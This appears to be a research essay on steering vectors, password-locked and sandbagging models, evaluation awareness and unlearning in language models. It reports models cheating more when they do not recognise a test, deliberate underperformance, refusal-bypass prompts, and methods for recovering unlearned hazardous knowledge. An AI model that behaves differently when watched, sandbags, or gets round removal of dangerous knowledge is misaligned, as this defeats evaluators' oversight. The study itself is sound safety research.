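Other researchers report smaller side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that sets how much of each trait vector to add for a given prompt. With this system, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the system added almost no steering on those questions, so the scores are weak evidence that steering leaves ability unchanged.

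*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers better evidence because the researchers measured ability after steering. They steered only a few *attention heads*, the components of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. This generally reduced the loss of ability, particularly for ordinary personality traits. For harmful personas, steering elsewhere sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction-following. The researchers infer that harmful behaviour partly shares circuits with factual reasoning. A model with a hostile persona may also give bad answers because a hostile character would do so.

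### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model's recognition that it is being tested is a representation of its situation rather than a tendency to behave well or badly, but it can affect what the model tends to do. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

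*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering to try to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests before releasing it, using directions related to evaluations and contrasts between real and fictional scenarios. With steering, the model mentioned tests less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong post, reports a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% with it.

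Anthropic later ran similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, suppressing the relevant directions made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In 43% of its audits of the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little idea of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed as a result.

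When steering makes a model misbehave more, the model may have stopped treating the situation as a test, or the steering may have disturbed it in some other way. gentic.news reported that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model, and also tried vectors from unrelated contrasts. The unrelated vectors changed its behaviour about as much as those for test recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features for sycophancy raised its recognition of tests about as much as steering with features for scheming.

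Scores on ability tests could help show whether steering a model's tendencies leaves its abilities unchanged. If a steered model misbehaves more and also gets worse at arithmetic, general disruption is a likely explanation for both. The misalignment rates for Sonnet 4.5 can't settle the question because they measure only behaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds a little evidence from a model trained to write a marker whenever it recognised a test. Telling the model that a scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering vectors had weaker effects. The researchers looked for the most effective steering method that didn't reduce performance, so the model kept its ability partly because they rejected methods that would have damaged it.

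*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program uses, to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. Leaving out type hints requires no new skill, so steering more plausibly changed the model's tendency than its ability.

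### A skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose hidden abilities they could verify. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included programming and mathematics.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill, and a password meets this condition because it contains nothing that would help solve a problem.

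A locked model has the same weights with and without the password, so its standing ability is the same in both cases. It is less obvious that the password changes its *willingness*, because without the password the model answers as a weaker model would instead of declining to answer. This may be closer to playing a part.

The design also makes internal differences hard to interpret. Differences between a locked model and the original may reflect fine-tuning in general rather than the lock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether evaluators can detect models that deliberately underperform. They found that probes for deception also gave false alarms on harmless models that fine-tuning had given odd habits. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that withhold an ability for reasons of their own.

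A suitable control would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same number of examples, in which the password changes something unrelated to skill, such as the language of the answer. If a direction distinguishes both copies from the original model, it probably reflects fine-tuning.

Comparing one locked model with and without its password avoids this problem, but the difference might consist of nothing more than the presence of an extra word. Suppose the lock covers mathematics but not history. Let M₁ and M₀ be the mean activations for mathematics questions with and without the password, and H₁ and H₀ those for history questions. We could compute

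d = (M₁ − M₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

If the password has the same effect on both subjects, that effect cancels out, and d contains what is particular to the locked subject. Even then, d might reflect imitating a weaker model at mathematics, which is not quite the same as being unwilling to do mathematics.

### The same weights under two instructions

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) avoided the effects of fine-tuning in their main experiment by changing only the prompt. They gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 MMLU questions under two sets of instructions. One set told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

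They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token before the answer, measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together across the questions, and linked the top 25% of pairs. Both networks therefore had the same number of links and could differ only in which heads were linked. They also used honest answers to a separate set of 400 questions to divide the heads into groups that tended to vary together, and kept these groups fixed.

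For each head, Niyigaba and colleagues measured the share of all other heads that were both in its group and linked to it, then averaged these shares. In Mistral-24B, using one common method for finding groups, the average was 7.0% under the honest instructions and 5.9% under the others. It was lower under the other instructions for all four models with all four methods they tried, by between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points.

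Rewording the honest instructions never changed the share by more than 0.24 points. On two of the models, the researchers also tried five other prompts, including an instruction to answer randomly and an instruction never to answer. These changed the share by between −0.18 and +0.21 points.

The prompt that told the model never to answer should make it at least as unwilling to give the right answer as the prompt to answer wrongly, but it hardly affected the network. The larger change under the wrong-answer prompt is therefore probably not a sign of unwillingness in general. It may come from the extra work of choosing a wrong answer, which is a different task from answering correctly or declining.

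Niyigaba and colleagues then selected the heads that had lost the most links within their groups and set their outputs to zero at that last token. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads. The results below are for two of the models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a school science test.

| Model and test | Told to answer incorrectly | Same, random heads removed | Same, selected heads removed |
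|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-24B, school science | 16.5% | 14.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, school science | 17.8% | 16.9% | 81.5% |

Removing the selected heads barely affected ability under the honest instructions. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points across all the models and grouping methods. The effect on withheld answers varied. On the full set of 13,228 MMLU questions, removing selected heads raised Mistral's accuracy by 12 to 18 points, depending on the measure of similarity between heads. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

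Under the honest instructions, the selected heads' outputs were about 10% to 20% larger than those of random heads from the same layers, so the selected heads weren't simply idle. Removing other heads with outputs of similar size didn't bring back the withheld answers.

We can tell from their answers alone that these models had some of the relevant knowledge. When told to answer incorrectly, Llama-3.3-70B got only 6.5% of the school science questions right, while random guessing among four options would get about 25%. It could hardly have scored so far below chance without information about which answers were right.

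Removing heads added less when training had built the underperformance into the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues tested four such versions of Mistral, giving each either five worked examples or an opening phrase that committed the model to answering correctly. Removing heads as well improved on these techniques by at most 1.4 points. In a wider comparison of nine trained models, selecting heads by their links always worked better than selecting those whose outputs changed most, by 1 to 50 points.

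Niyigaba and colleagues also computed a direction, the difference between the mean activations under the honest and dishonest instructions. As they removed more of the selected heads, activations moved further towards the honest side and accuracy rose. Removing matched random heads had little effect on either. They don't assume that the movement causes the rise in accuracy, and they say that their methods don't establish a causal relationship between the networks and withholding.

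### Whether any result is a double dissociation

None of these experiments shows a double dissociation, which requires one intervention that changes willingness but not ability and another that changes ability but not willingness. Ablating the refusal direction in chat models comes close to the first, as does removing the selected heads under prompted withholding, but no experiment here provides the second.

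The results could arise because answering incorrectly on purpose is harder than answering honestly. The model has to follow an unusual instruction and identify an answer to avoid, so a small disturbance might prevent deliberate errors before it affected honest answers. The comparisons with random heads count against a simple version of this explanation. But the selected heads might carry the instruction to the place where the model chooses its answer. Removing them would then be much like deleting the instruction from the prompt, which would tell us little about a standing reluctance.

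We can work out what a double dissociation would look like in this setting. Suppose a model knows the answers to a proportion k of questions with four options, and guesses the rest at random. If it always avoids the answers it knows when told to answer incorrectly, its accuracy will be

k + (1 − k)/4 under honest instructions, and (1 − k)/4 under the others.

The difference between the two is k, the proportion it knows. If k is 0.8, the two interventions should produce these results:

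| Intervention | Honest instructions | Told to answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 5% |
| Stops the withholding | 85% | 85% |
| Reduces knowledge from 0.8 to 0.2 | 40% | 20% |

Reducing the model's knowledge lowers its honest score but raises its score when it tries to be wrong, because it has fewer right answers to avoid. Removing selected heads produces a pattern like the one in the second row, although the recovery is often incomplete. To complete the dissociation, a researcher would have to find a different set of heads, or a direction, whose removal produced the pattern in the third row.

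## Whether steering removes a capability or masks it

Suppose a company serves a model that gets 90% of a set of chemistry questions right. The company then starts adding a vector to the activations in every run, and the score falls to 25%, which is what guessing among four options would produce. The weights are exactly as they were. There is a short argument that the model can still do chemistry:

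1. Steering doesn't change a model's weights.
2. The weights are the causal basis of the model's capabilities.
3. A disposition lasts as long as its causal basis.
4. Capabilities are dispositions, so steering can mask a capability but can't remove it.

The premises are all close to true, but each needs a qualification, and the qualifications affect what the conclusion covers.

### A vector stored among the weights

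Steering by definition leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can differ very little from editing them. In many networks, a layer adds a fixed vector called a *bias* to its output, and biases count as weights. If a toy model has two numbers per activation, one layer's bias is (0.5, 0), and the steering code adds (3, 0) straight after that layer, then deleting the code and changing the bias to (3.5, 0) would give the same output for every prompt.

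No test of their answers could tell the steered model from the edited one, so it would be odd if only the steered model could do chemistry. We could say that the edited bias is also only a mask, but then we would have to accept intrinsic masks. Choi and Handfield, who reject intrinsic masks, can reply that we are comparing different objects, because the edited weights contain the obstacle and the steered model's weights don't. On either view, the premise supports a conclusion about the weights, but it is less clear what follows about the system people use.

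In both versions, a single subtraction restores the model's performance in chemistry, with no further data or training. Whatever made the model good at chemistry must therefore still be there.

### Whether activations belong to the basis

Voudouris and colleagues give a model's weights and architecture as the causal basis of its mathematical ability. The basis has to include the architecture because the same weights would produce nonsense if a program ran the layers in reverse order. But if the program is part of the basis, someone could argue that steering code slightly changes the program, and therefore the basis.

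A different objection is that activations also help cause the answer. If they are part of the ability's basis, steering changes that basis at the moment a question arrives. This is how a reverse-cycle fink works, such as a device that makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. Steering would then remove the ability for as long as the steering code ran.

However, a reverse-cycle fink can remove a disposition's basis only if that basis exists before the test. The wire is live before the conductor touches it, whereas an idle model has no activations. If a question's activations were part of the basis, an idle model would lack the ability to answer and would gain it each time someone asked, so every model would be finkish, steered or not. It makes more sense to treat these activations as part of the process that produces the answer, just as a glass cup's deformation is part of the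 process between the blow and the break. Packing masks the cup's fragility by preventing the deformation, and a steering vector masks an ability by preventing the activations from taking their usual values.

An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to pass on from them. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors controlling refusal work mainly by changing what the heads pass on, rather than where they read from. When the researchers froze the pattern of which tokens each head read from, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness across three families of models. This looks more like interrupting the use of a capability than removing its basis, although a vector that suppressed a skill might work differently from one that controls refusal.

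Some activations seem to be part of a capability's basis, such as those stored from a table of atomic weights that a user has pasted into the conversation. Steering code that waited for a chemistry question and then overwrote these stored activations would be a fink, because it would remove part of the basis just as the capability was needed. If the code changed only the new activations at that moment, it would be a mask, because the stored ones would remain intact.

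### Whether keeping the basis is enough

The claim that a disposition lasts as long as its basis is close to Lewis's reason for calling the sorcerer's glass fragile.

Choi would disagree. On his view, the steered model is disposed to answer when asked *without the vector*, but is not disposed to answer when asked. Both sides predict that the model will fail to answer a plain question while the vector is on and will answer it once the vector is off, so no experiment on the model could settle which of them is using "disposed" correctly.

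The claim that a steered model keeps its capability is false for specific abilities, because a user of the steered service can't get good chemistry answers while the steering is on. So the argument shows at most that the weights keep a general ability.

### The glass and its box

Whether steering removes a capability or masks it depends largely on what "the model" refers to. Voudouris and colleagues list several candidates: the function the weights define, that function with a system prompt and safety filters, that system in conversation with a user, and a product with search tools and fact-checkers. These can have different dispositions.

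They compare the situation to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, though the glass and box together may not be, and an evaluator has to avoid reporting a measurement of one as a fact about the other. A steering vector can act like the box. When the chemistry score falls to 25%, the evaluator is measuring the model and vector together, and the weights still have the disposition they had before.

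Voudouris and colleagues add that a strong shake can still break a glass in its box. Similarly, some prompts can still get an answer from a model steered to decline. Suppose the toy model declines a question whenever the first number in its activation is above 2, and the steering code adds (3, 0). A plain question with the activation (1, 4) moves to (4, 4), and the model declines. The same question inside a story might have the activation (−2, 4), which moves only to (1, 4), so the model answers. An evaluator who knew the unsteered activations and the steering vector could predict which prompts the model would still answer, but one who tested only the steered system could easily miss the story prompt.

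Harding and Sharadin propose that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. Anything evaluators vary belongs to the background conditions. For their own purposes, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat the rest of the software as background because researchers vary it. They also say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it seems right to speak of a new model.

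If the company adds its vector in every test, then under the rule, the vector is part of the model. That model can't do chemistry, assuming no prompt overcomes the vector. But if one evaluator switches the vector off, the vector becomes a background condition. The model then reliably succeeds under at least one condition, so on their account it can do chemistry. The evaluator seems to have given the model an ability just by switching the vector off.

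We can defend the rule against this objection if we read it as a rule about what to call "the model". The weights alone could always do chemistry, the weights combined with the vector never could, and the evaluator's test changed only which of the two we give that name. Harding and Sharadin describe the choice as largely conventional, which fits this reading. But then we can't use the rule to decide which of the two systems to worry about.

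### The served model and the released weights

Whether it matters that steering only masks a capability depends on who will have access to what. Suppose an evaluator tests a company's steered service, finds that it scores 25% on a chemistry test, and writes that the model has no useful knowledge of chemistry. A year later the company publishes the same weights, and anyone who runs them without steering gets 90%. The evaluator's result was accurate for the service, but the conclusion about the model's knowledge was wrong about the weights.

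An evaluator who tested only the weights would make the opposite mistake. The reported score would be 90%, which overstates what customers can do through a service whose steering vector they can't turn off. Voudouris and colleagues recommend that every evaluation examine the system people use, and add that safety evaluations may need to examine the underlying model more thoroughly. For a steered model, this means reporting at least two scores and stating which system each belongs to.

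| System | Does the vector apply? | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|
| The company's service | Always | 25% |
| The service during a fault in the steering code | No | 90% |
| Published or stolen weights | Only if the person running them adds it | 90% |
| Published weights with the vector stored as a bias | Until someone subtracts it | 25%, then 90% |

These figures extend the invented example. The option in the last row is the least secure for a company that wants to publish weights with the limit built in, because anyone with an earlier copy of the weights could recover the vector by subtracting the old biases from the new ones.

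### Suppressing one subject

The invented vector lowers the chemistry score, but it may have lowered every other score too. A vector that made a model output random letters would also bring chemistry down to 25%. To say that steering masks a *particular* capability, we need evidence that the model still shows its other capabilities.

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used vectors to train new weights to suppress one kind of knowledge in two models of about 7 billion weights, instead of adding the vectors at run time. They tested the models on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

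The scores for hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while those for general knowledge fell by less than 7 points:

| Model | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unmodified | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, trained with a truthfulness vector | 54.9% | 28.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, trained with a random vector | 55.9% | 25.6% |
| Mistral-7B, unmodified | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a truthfulness vector | 53.0% | 25.0% |
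| Mistral-7B, trained with a random vector | 53.6% | 25.5% |

The training was selective because it pushed activations along the vector for texts about the hazardous subjects and kept them in place for ordinary texts. The vector's direction can't explain the selectivity, since truthfulness has no special connection with viruses or hacking, and a random vector worked about as well. Steering with a fixed vector pushes activations along it whatever the text is about.

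Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, warn that steering every input in the same way often distorts answers that the model should still give. They wrote steering code that treats different inputs differently, for models that take both images and text. They replaced the fixed vector with a function of the activation,

h' = h + λ f(h),

where λ sets the strength. They chose f so that it would be close to a fixed vector d for content the model should withhold, and zero for content it should keep. A small case shows how this can work. Suppose questions to keep have activations such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a question to withhold has the activation (2, 1). If f multiplies d by the activation's second number, it gives d for the question to withhold and nothing for the others.

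Ding and colleagues use a linear function f, so if f is zero for two activations, it is also zero for any sum of multiples of them. The method therefore can't suppress answers to a question whose activation is a sum of multiples of the activations for the questions to keep. If the questions to keep also included one at (0, 2), f would have to be zero everywhere and the steering would do nothing. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for f to separate the two sets of questions. Ding and colleagues report that their method suppressed the chosen content better than existing methods that retrain the weights, with little damage to other answers.

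So steering can probably be selective, but it may not erase anything, despite the method's name. To find d, the researchers contrasted harmful requests that a model refused with versions that used altered images and carefully worded prompts to get past its refusals. The vector d therefore points from complying towards refusing. Adding it for requests about one person's private details makes the model decline to give them, much as it would decline to give instructions for making a weapon. This masks the details by making the model reluctant to share them, and may leave its ability to do so intact.

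Ding and colleagues list reversibility as an advantage of the approach. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, consider it a defect. They are concerned with people's legal right to have their personal data removed from a trained model, and they object that steering changes activations only temporarily and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They also object that steering should apply only to the people who asked to be forgotten, which Ding and colleagues' function tries to achieve.

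Orsingher and colleagues' remaining objection is that steering works poorly when many people ask to be forgotten. The usual steering vector is the mean activation for the people to forget minus the mean for everyone else. If ten people ask, their mean might be (4, 2) and the others' (1, 0), so the vector is (3, 2). If thousands ask, and they are a fair cross-section of the population, their mean might be (1.1, 0.1). The vector shrinks to (0.1, 0.1), which hardly distinguishes them from anyone else. The researchers therefore use steering only to produce activations for training, and change the model's weights.

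Once steering is turned off, it has no effect on new conversations, but its effects can last within a conversation where it was used. If a steered model writes that carbon has an atomic weight of 14, that sentence stays in the context, and the model may rely on it several questions later without any steering.

### Steering a model to reason

Steering can also raise a score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of research on models' internals, describes vectors that "unlock latent capabilities on demand", for example on hard mathematical problems, without changing the weights. Calling this "unlocking" assumes that the model already had the capability.

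The argument about suppression doesn't establish that a skill produced by steering was already in the model. If steering leaves the weights alone, it can't put a new skill into them, but the skill might be in the vector or in the code that chooses when to add it. For example, a program could solve a problem with a calculator and then steer a model to write the answer, using one vector for each digit. Ten vectors would be enough to write any number. The model would write the right answer, but mostly because of the program, so it would only be mimicking the skill.

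Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on this question in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. A *base model* is trained to continue text, and a *thinking model* is a base model further trained to reason at length. The researchers asked what the further training adds and tried to reproduce the difference with steering vectors.

They first sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards what the thinking model would write next. They then ran the two models side by side. When both predicted the same next token, the program used it. When the predictions differed, the program identified the kind of step from the thinking model's activations and added the matching vector to the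 base model, which then produced the token.

They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

(steered score − base score) / (thinking score − base score).

If the base model scored 40%, the thinking model 80% and the steered model 70%, the result would be 30/40, or 75%.

On three sets of math problems, steering recovered an average of about 76% for the four pairs whose thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The average was only 11% for the four pairs whose thinking model learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. The two smallest of those pairs gained almost nothing, and the larger two recovered 15% to 20%. A ninth model, trained both ways, recovered about 20%.

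Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones. They argue that the steered model has too few vectors to be succeeding by memorising outputs. That is correct, but the thinking model sees each problem as it runs, and a sequence built from only a few vectors can carry a lot of information. With 15 vectors and 20 steered tokens, there are 15²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3 × 10²³.

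I doubt that is what happened, in the sense of a hidden code for the answer, since the researchers trained the vectors to produce kinds of reasoning. -

The thinking model more plausibly helps in a subtler way, by detecting the base model's mistakes. Suppose the base model is about to write that 17 × 24 is 398, and the thinking model predicts 408. The disagreement triggers a vector, perhaps the one for checking, and the base model writes something else. Any improvement is then partly due to the thinking model.

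The weak results for imitation are some evidence against this explanation. Those thinking models were about as good at mathematics, so they should have been able to notice just as many mistakes. But their vectors were worse at making the base model write what the thinking model would have written, so the thinking models may have noticed the mistakes but been unable to do much about them.

Even if the thinking model supplied only the timing, the base model may not have been able to reason all along. Someone who can play every bar of a sonata, but only when a teacher points to the next one, can't yet play the sonata. Vetter and Jaster similarly held that Betty couldn't add while in a coma, because she couldn't start the process. By that standard, the base model has the component skills but lacks at least part of the ability to use them to solve a long problem.

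### Telling an unmasked skill from a supplied one

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler intervention, boosting a single internal feature at only the first step of an answer. This was enough to make models reason step by step, even when prompted not to, and it raised accuracy on problems that need reasoning. The intervention left less room for outside help because no second model was monitoring the rest of the answer to correct mistakes.

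Boosting the feature added little when a model was already reasoning or when a question mainly required recalling a fact. On some recall questions, the steered model's output included a statement that step-by-step reasoning was unnecessary. We should expect these results if steering starts a process the model can carry out by itself and the benefit comes from that process.

Results from a trained vector deserve more suspicion than results from boosting an existing feature, because training can store information in the vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while the answers to 800 four-option questions take up only 1,600. If researchers trained the vector on the test questions, a high score could come from the vector rather than the model, so they need to test it on new questions.

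When steering responds to each problem, as in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the best control would go beyond new questions and give the base model a different problem from the one that guided the steering. A researcher could record which vectors the program adds, and after which steps, while the models work out how many pencils are in 23 boxes of 17, then replay the same steering while the base model works on 24 boxes of 17. If the base model answers 408, it did the multiplication itself, whereas if it answers 391, the steering carried the answer to the old problem. Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to add uses the same change from 23 to 24, but applies it to the prompt instead of the steering.

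A third possible result is that the steered model does no better than the unsteered one and its wrong answers don't cluster around 391. In that case, the thinking model was probably catching mistakes specific to the original run.

| Control | If steering unmasks a skill | If steering supplies the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the steering from a similar problem | Right answer to the new problem | Answer to the old problem, or no gain |
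| Add the vectors on a fixed schedule, with no second model | Much of the gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Steer a model known to lack the skill | Little or no gain | A similar gain |

A researcher should also try random vectors of the same length at the same moments. If these helped as much, the kind of reasoning step each vector represents would not matter, and the benefit might come from moving the base model away from a bad first choice.

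Password-locked models would suit the last control in the table, because researchers know what these models can do. Suppose a locked model without its password and the weaker model it imitates both solve 30% of a set of problems. A researcher gives each the same kind of steering, trained on the same amount of data and guided by the same thinking model. If the locked model rises to 75% and the weaker one to 35%, most of the locked model's improvement must depend on something that only its weights contain. If both rise to 75%, the steering could have supplied the skill to either model, and the locked model's success would no longer be evidence that steering had found a hidden capability.

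## Whether changing the weights removes a capability

Anyone who runs a steered model's weights without the steering code gets the original model back. A company that wants to publish a model without some of its knowledge therefore has to change the weights. *Unlearning* means changing them so that the model no longer shows a particular piece of knowledge or skill. The change is copied along with the weights, but that doesn't prove the knowledge or skill is gone. A steering vector stored as a bias is copied too, and subtracting it restores the original model.

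### Training activations off course

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) in 2024. It is close to a permanent form of steering. Like Dang and colleagues' training with a random vector, it pushes activations for unwanted texts in a random direction and keeps those for ordinary texts in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe an objective with one part for each of these aims. In symbols, training tries to minimise

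average of ‖h − cu‖² over unwanted texts + average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary texts.

Here h is the current activation, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text, u is the random direction, and c sets how far to push. The double bars stand for a vector's length.

Suppose u = (0, 1) and c = 10, and the original activations are (3, 1) for a sentence about viruses and (1, 2) for one about gardening. Before training, the first part is 3² + 9² = 90 and the second is 0. If training moves the virus activation to (1, 8) and the gardening activation to (1, 3), the parts become 1² + 2² = 5 and 1² = 1, so the total falls from 90 to 6. The model now processes gardening slightly differently. For viruses, its later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process.

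Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *CRISP* that RMU trains only early layers. The weights in the later layers are unchanged, so any knowledge they hold is still there, even if the usual activations no longer reach it. This looks more like packing a glass, which masks its fragility, than melting it down, which removes it. But the change is inside the model, so anyone who rejects intrinsic masks would need another term for it.

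RMU can also leave a model writing nonsense about the unwanted subject. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead trained models to respond that they couldn't answer. They computed

r = (mean activation for questions the model already declines) − (mean activation for questions to forget),

and trained a single weight matrix so that its output would shift by r for the questions to forget and stay the same for the others. The questions that the model already declined were either harmful requests or questions about invented countries, creatures and laws. The matrix is linear, so the method has the same limit as Ding and colleagues' steering function.

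In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a model had learned the date of a contract between two invented companies. After unlearning with LUNAR, it responded that it couldn't determine the date. A model retrained without the contract made up a date. LUNAR's response is more useful, but it is closer to a trained refusal than to the answer from the retrained model, which didn't know the date.

CRISP uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics. Ashuach and colleagues choose the features that are much more active on unwanted texts than on harmless ones, then train the model to keep their activity low on the unwanted texts. They compared CRISP with RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, using the hazardous biology questions from WMDP. Guessing would score 25% on all three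 tests in this table.

| Model | Hazardous biology | School and college biology | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency on related topics, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

Both methods are fairly selective, and CRISP does less damage to ordinary biology. But the fall in fluency is a reason to doubt that either method only removes knowledge, because someone who has never studied virology can still write a clear sentence about infections, even if it is wrong.

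Ashuach and colleagues contrast CRISP with suppressing the same kind of features at run time, which leaves the knowledge in the model. CRISP's changes last, but this shows only how long the suppression continues. Researchers have to try to recover the knowledge to find out whether it is gone.

### What recovery tests found

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compared unlearned models' weights with the originals to find the directions that unlearning had changed most. They then steered the models away from those changes. An RMU version of Zephyr-7B regained 76.92% of its performance on hazardous biology and 38.61% on cybersecurity, with little effect on its general knowledge. (These are probably shares of the accuracy it had lost, since 38.61% of the original score would almost certainly be worse than guessing.)

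Knowledge was hardest to recover from a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this training had edited the knowledge more deeply. They may be right, but their method works best on changes concentrated in a few directions, so recovery could also have failed because the changes were more spread out. A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better method may later succeed.

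Knowledge of invented people makes a cleaner test, since researchers know exactly when a model learned it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models about 200 invented authors, using twenty questions and answers for each. They then trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer for two of the authors, and repeated this with five different selections. When a Qwen model learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on questions about those authors fell from 93% to about 3%.

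The results in other languages suggest that the model knew more than its answers showed, even before unlearning. The same model scored only 11% when the questions and answers were in German. When the researchers asked in German but told it to answer in English, the score rose by 61 points. An evaluator who tested it only in German would have thought it knew very little about these authors.

Unlearning also spread between languages. A model taught in Turkish scored 99% in Turkish and only 11% in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Xiang and colleagues infer that the languages share an internal representation of the facts, and that unlearning mostly affects the later step of turning them into an answer. Activations in the early and middle layers changed little, but this is weak evidence for their view by itself, because the activations for unrelated questions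 were also very similar.

Steering gave stronger evidence. Using a direction computed from English questions, the researchers recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a Gemma model. The direction worked to some extent in all five languages they tested. They conclude that unlearning suppressed the facts without erasing them. This may not hold for facts that a model learns in its original training, where they may appear in thousands of documents.

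Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect suppressed knowledge without recovering it. They took questions about a subject, made a version of each with the identifying names replaced, and subtracted the second activation from the first. If a model knows the subject, they reasoned, the differences should point in similar directions. If it doesn't, they should scatter, which the researchers call *activation fragmentation*. One of their measures averages the squared distance between pairs of unit vectors,

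‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for perpendicular ones. Across ten models, the average was about 1.2 higher for invented authors than for Harry Potter.

Knowledge may not explain all of this difference. The hundred questions about invented authors must cover at least five people, since each author has only twenty questions, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Even a model that knew both subjects might well show more scatter on the author questions. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the subject, which they consider too expensive.

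The results after unlearning don't depend on that comparison. In one Llama model, training against the right answers reduced the overlap between its answers and the right ones to zero, yet two measures of fragmentation hardly changed. RMU changed the geometry more but didn't erase the signs of knowledge.

Fragmentation is still hard to use as a measure of remaining knowledge. Across about 45 unlearned models, more fragmentation went with less recovery from examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but a related measure of fragmentation went with more recovery from steering (+0.48). If fragmentation simply meant that the knowledge was gone, it should make every kind of recovery harder. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a fragmented representation gives steering more directions to use, but they haven't tested this.

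### Whether the recovery method supplied the answer

A recovered answer might come from the recovery method instead of the model. In an extreme case, a researcher could subtract the unlearned weights from the original ones and add the difference back. This would restore the original weights, but it wouldn't show that the unlearned weights still contained the knowledge.

A steering vector can do the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose a researcher asks the original model "Who wrote this novel?", records an activation after the model has retrieved the name, and adds it to the unlearned model's activation for the same question. The unlearned model may then give the right name, but only because the vector contained it, which would make the vector a mimic like the Hater of Styrofoam.

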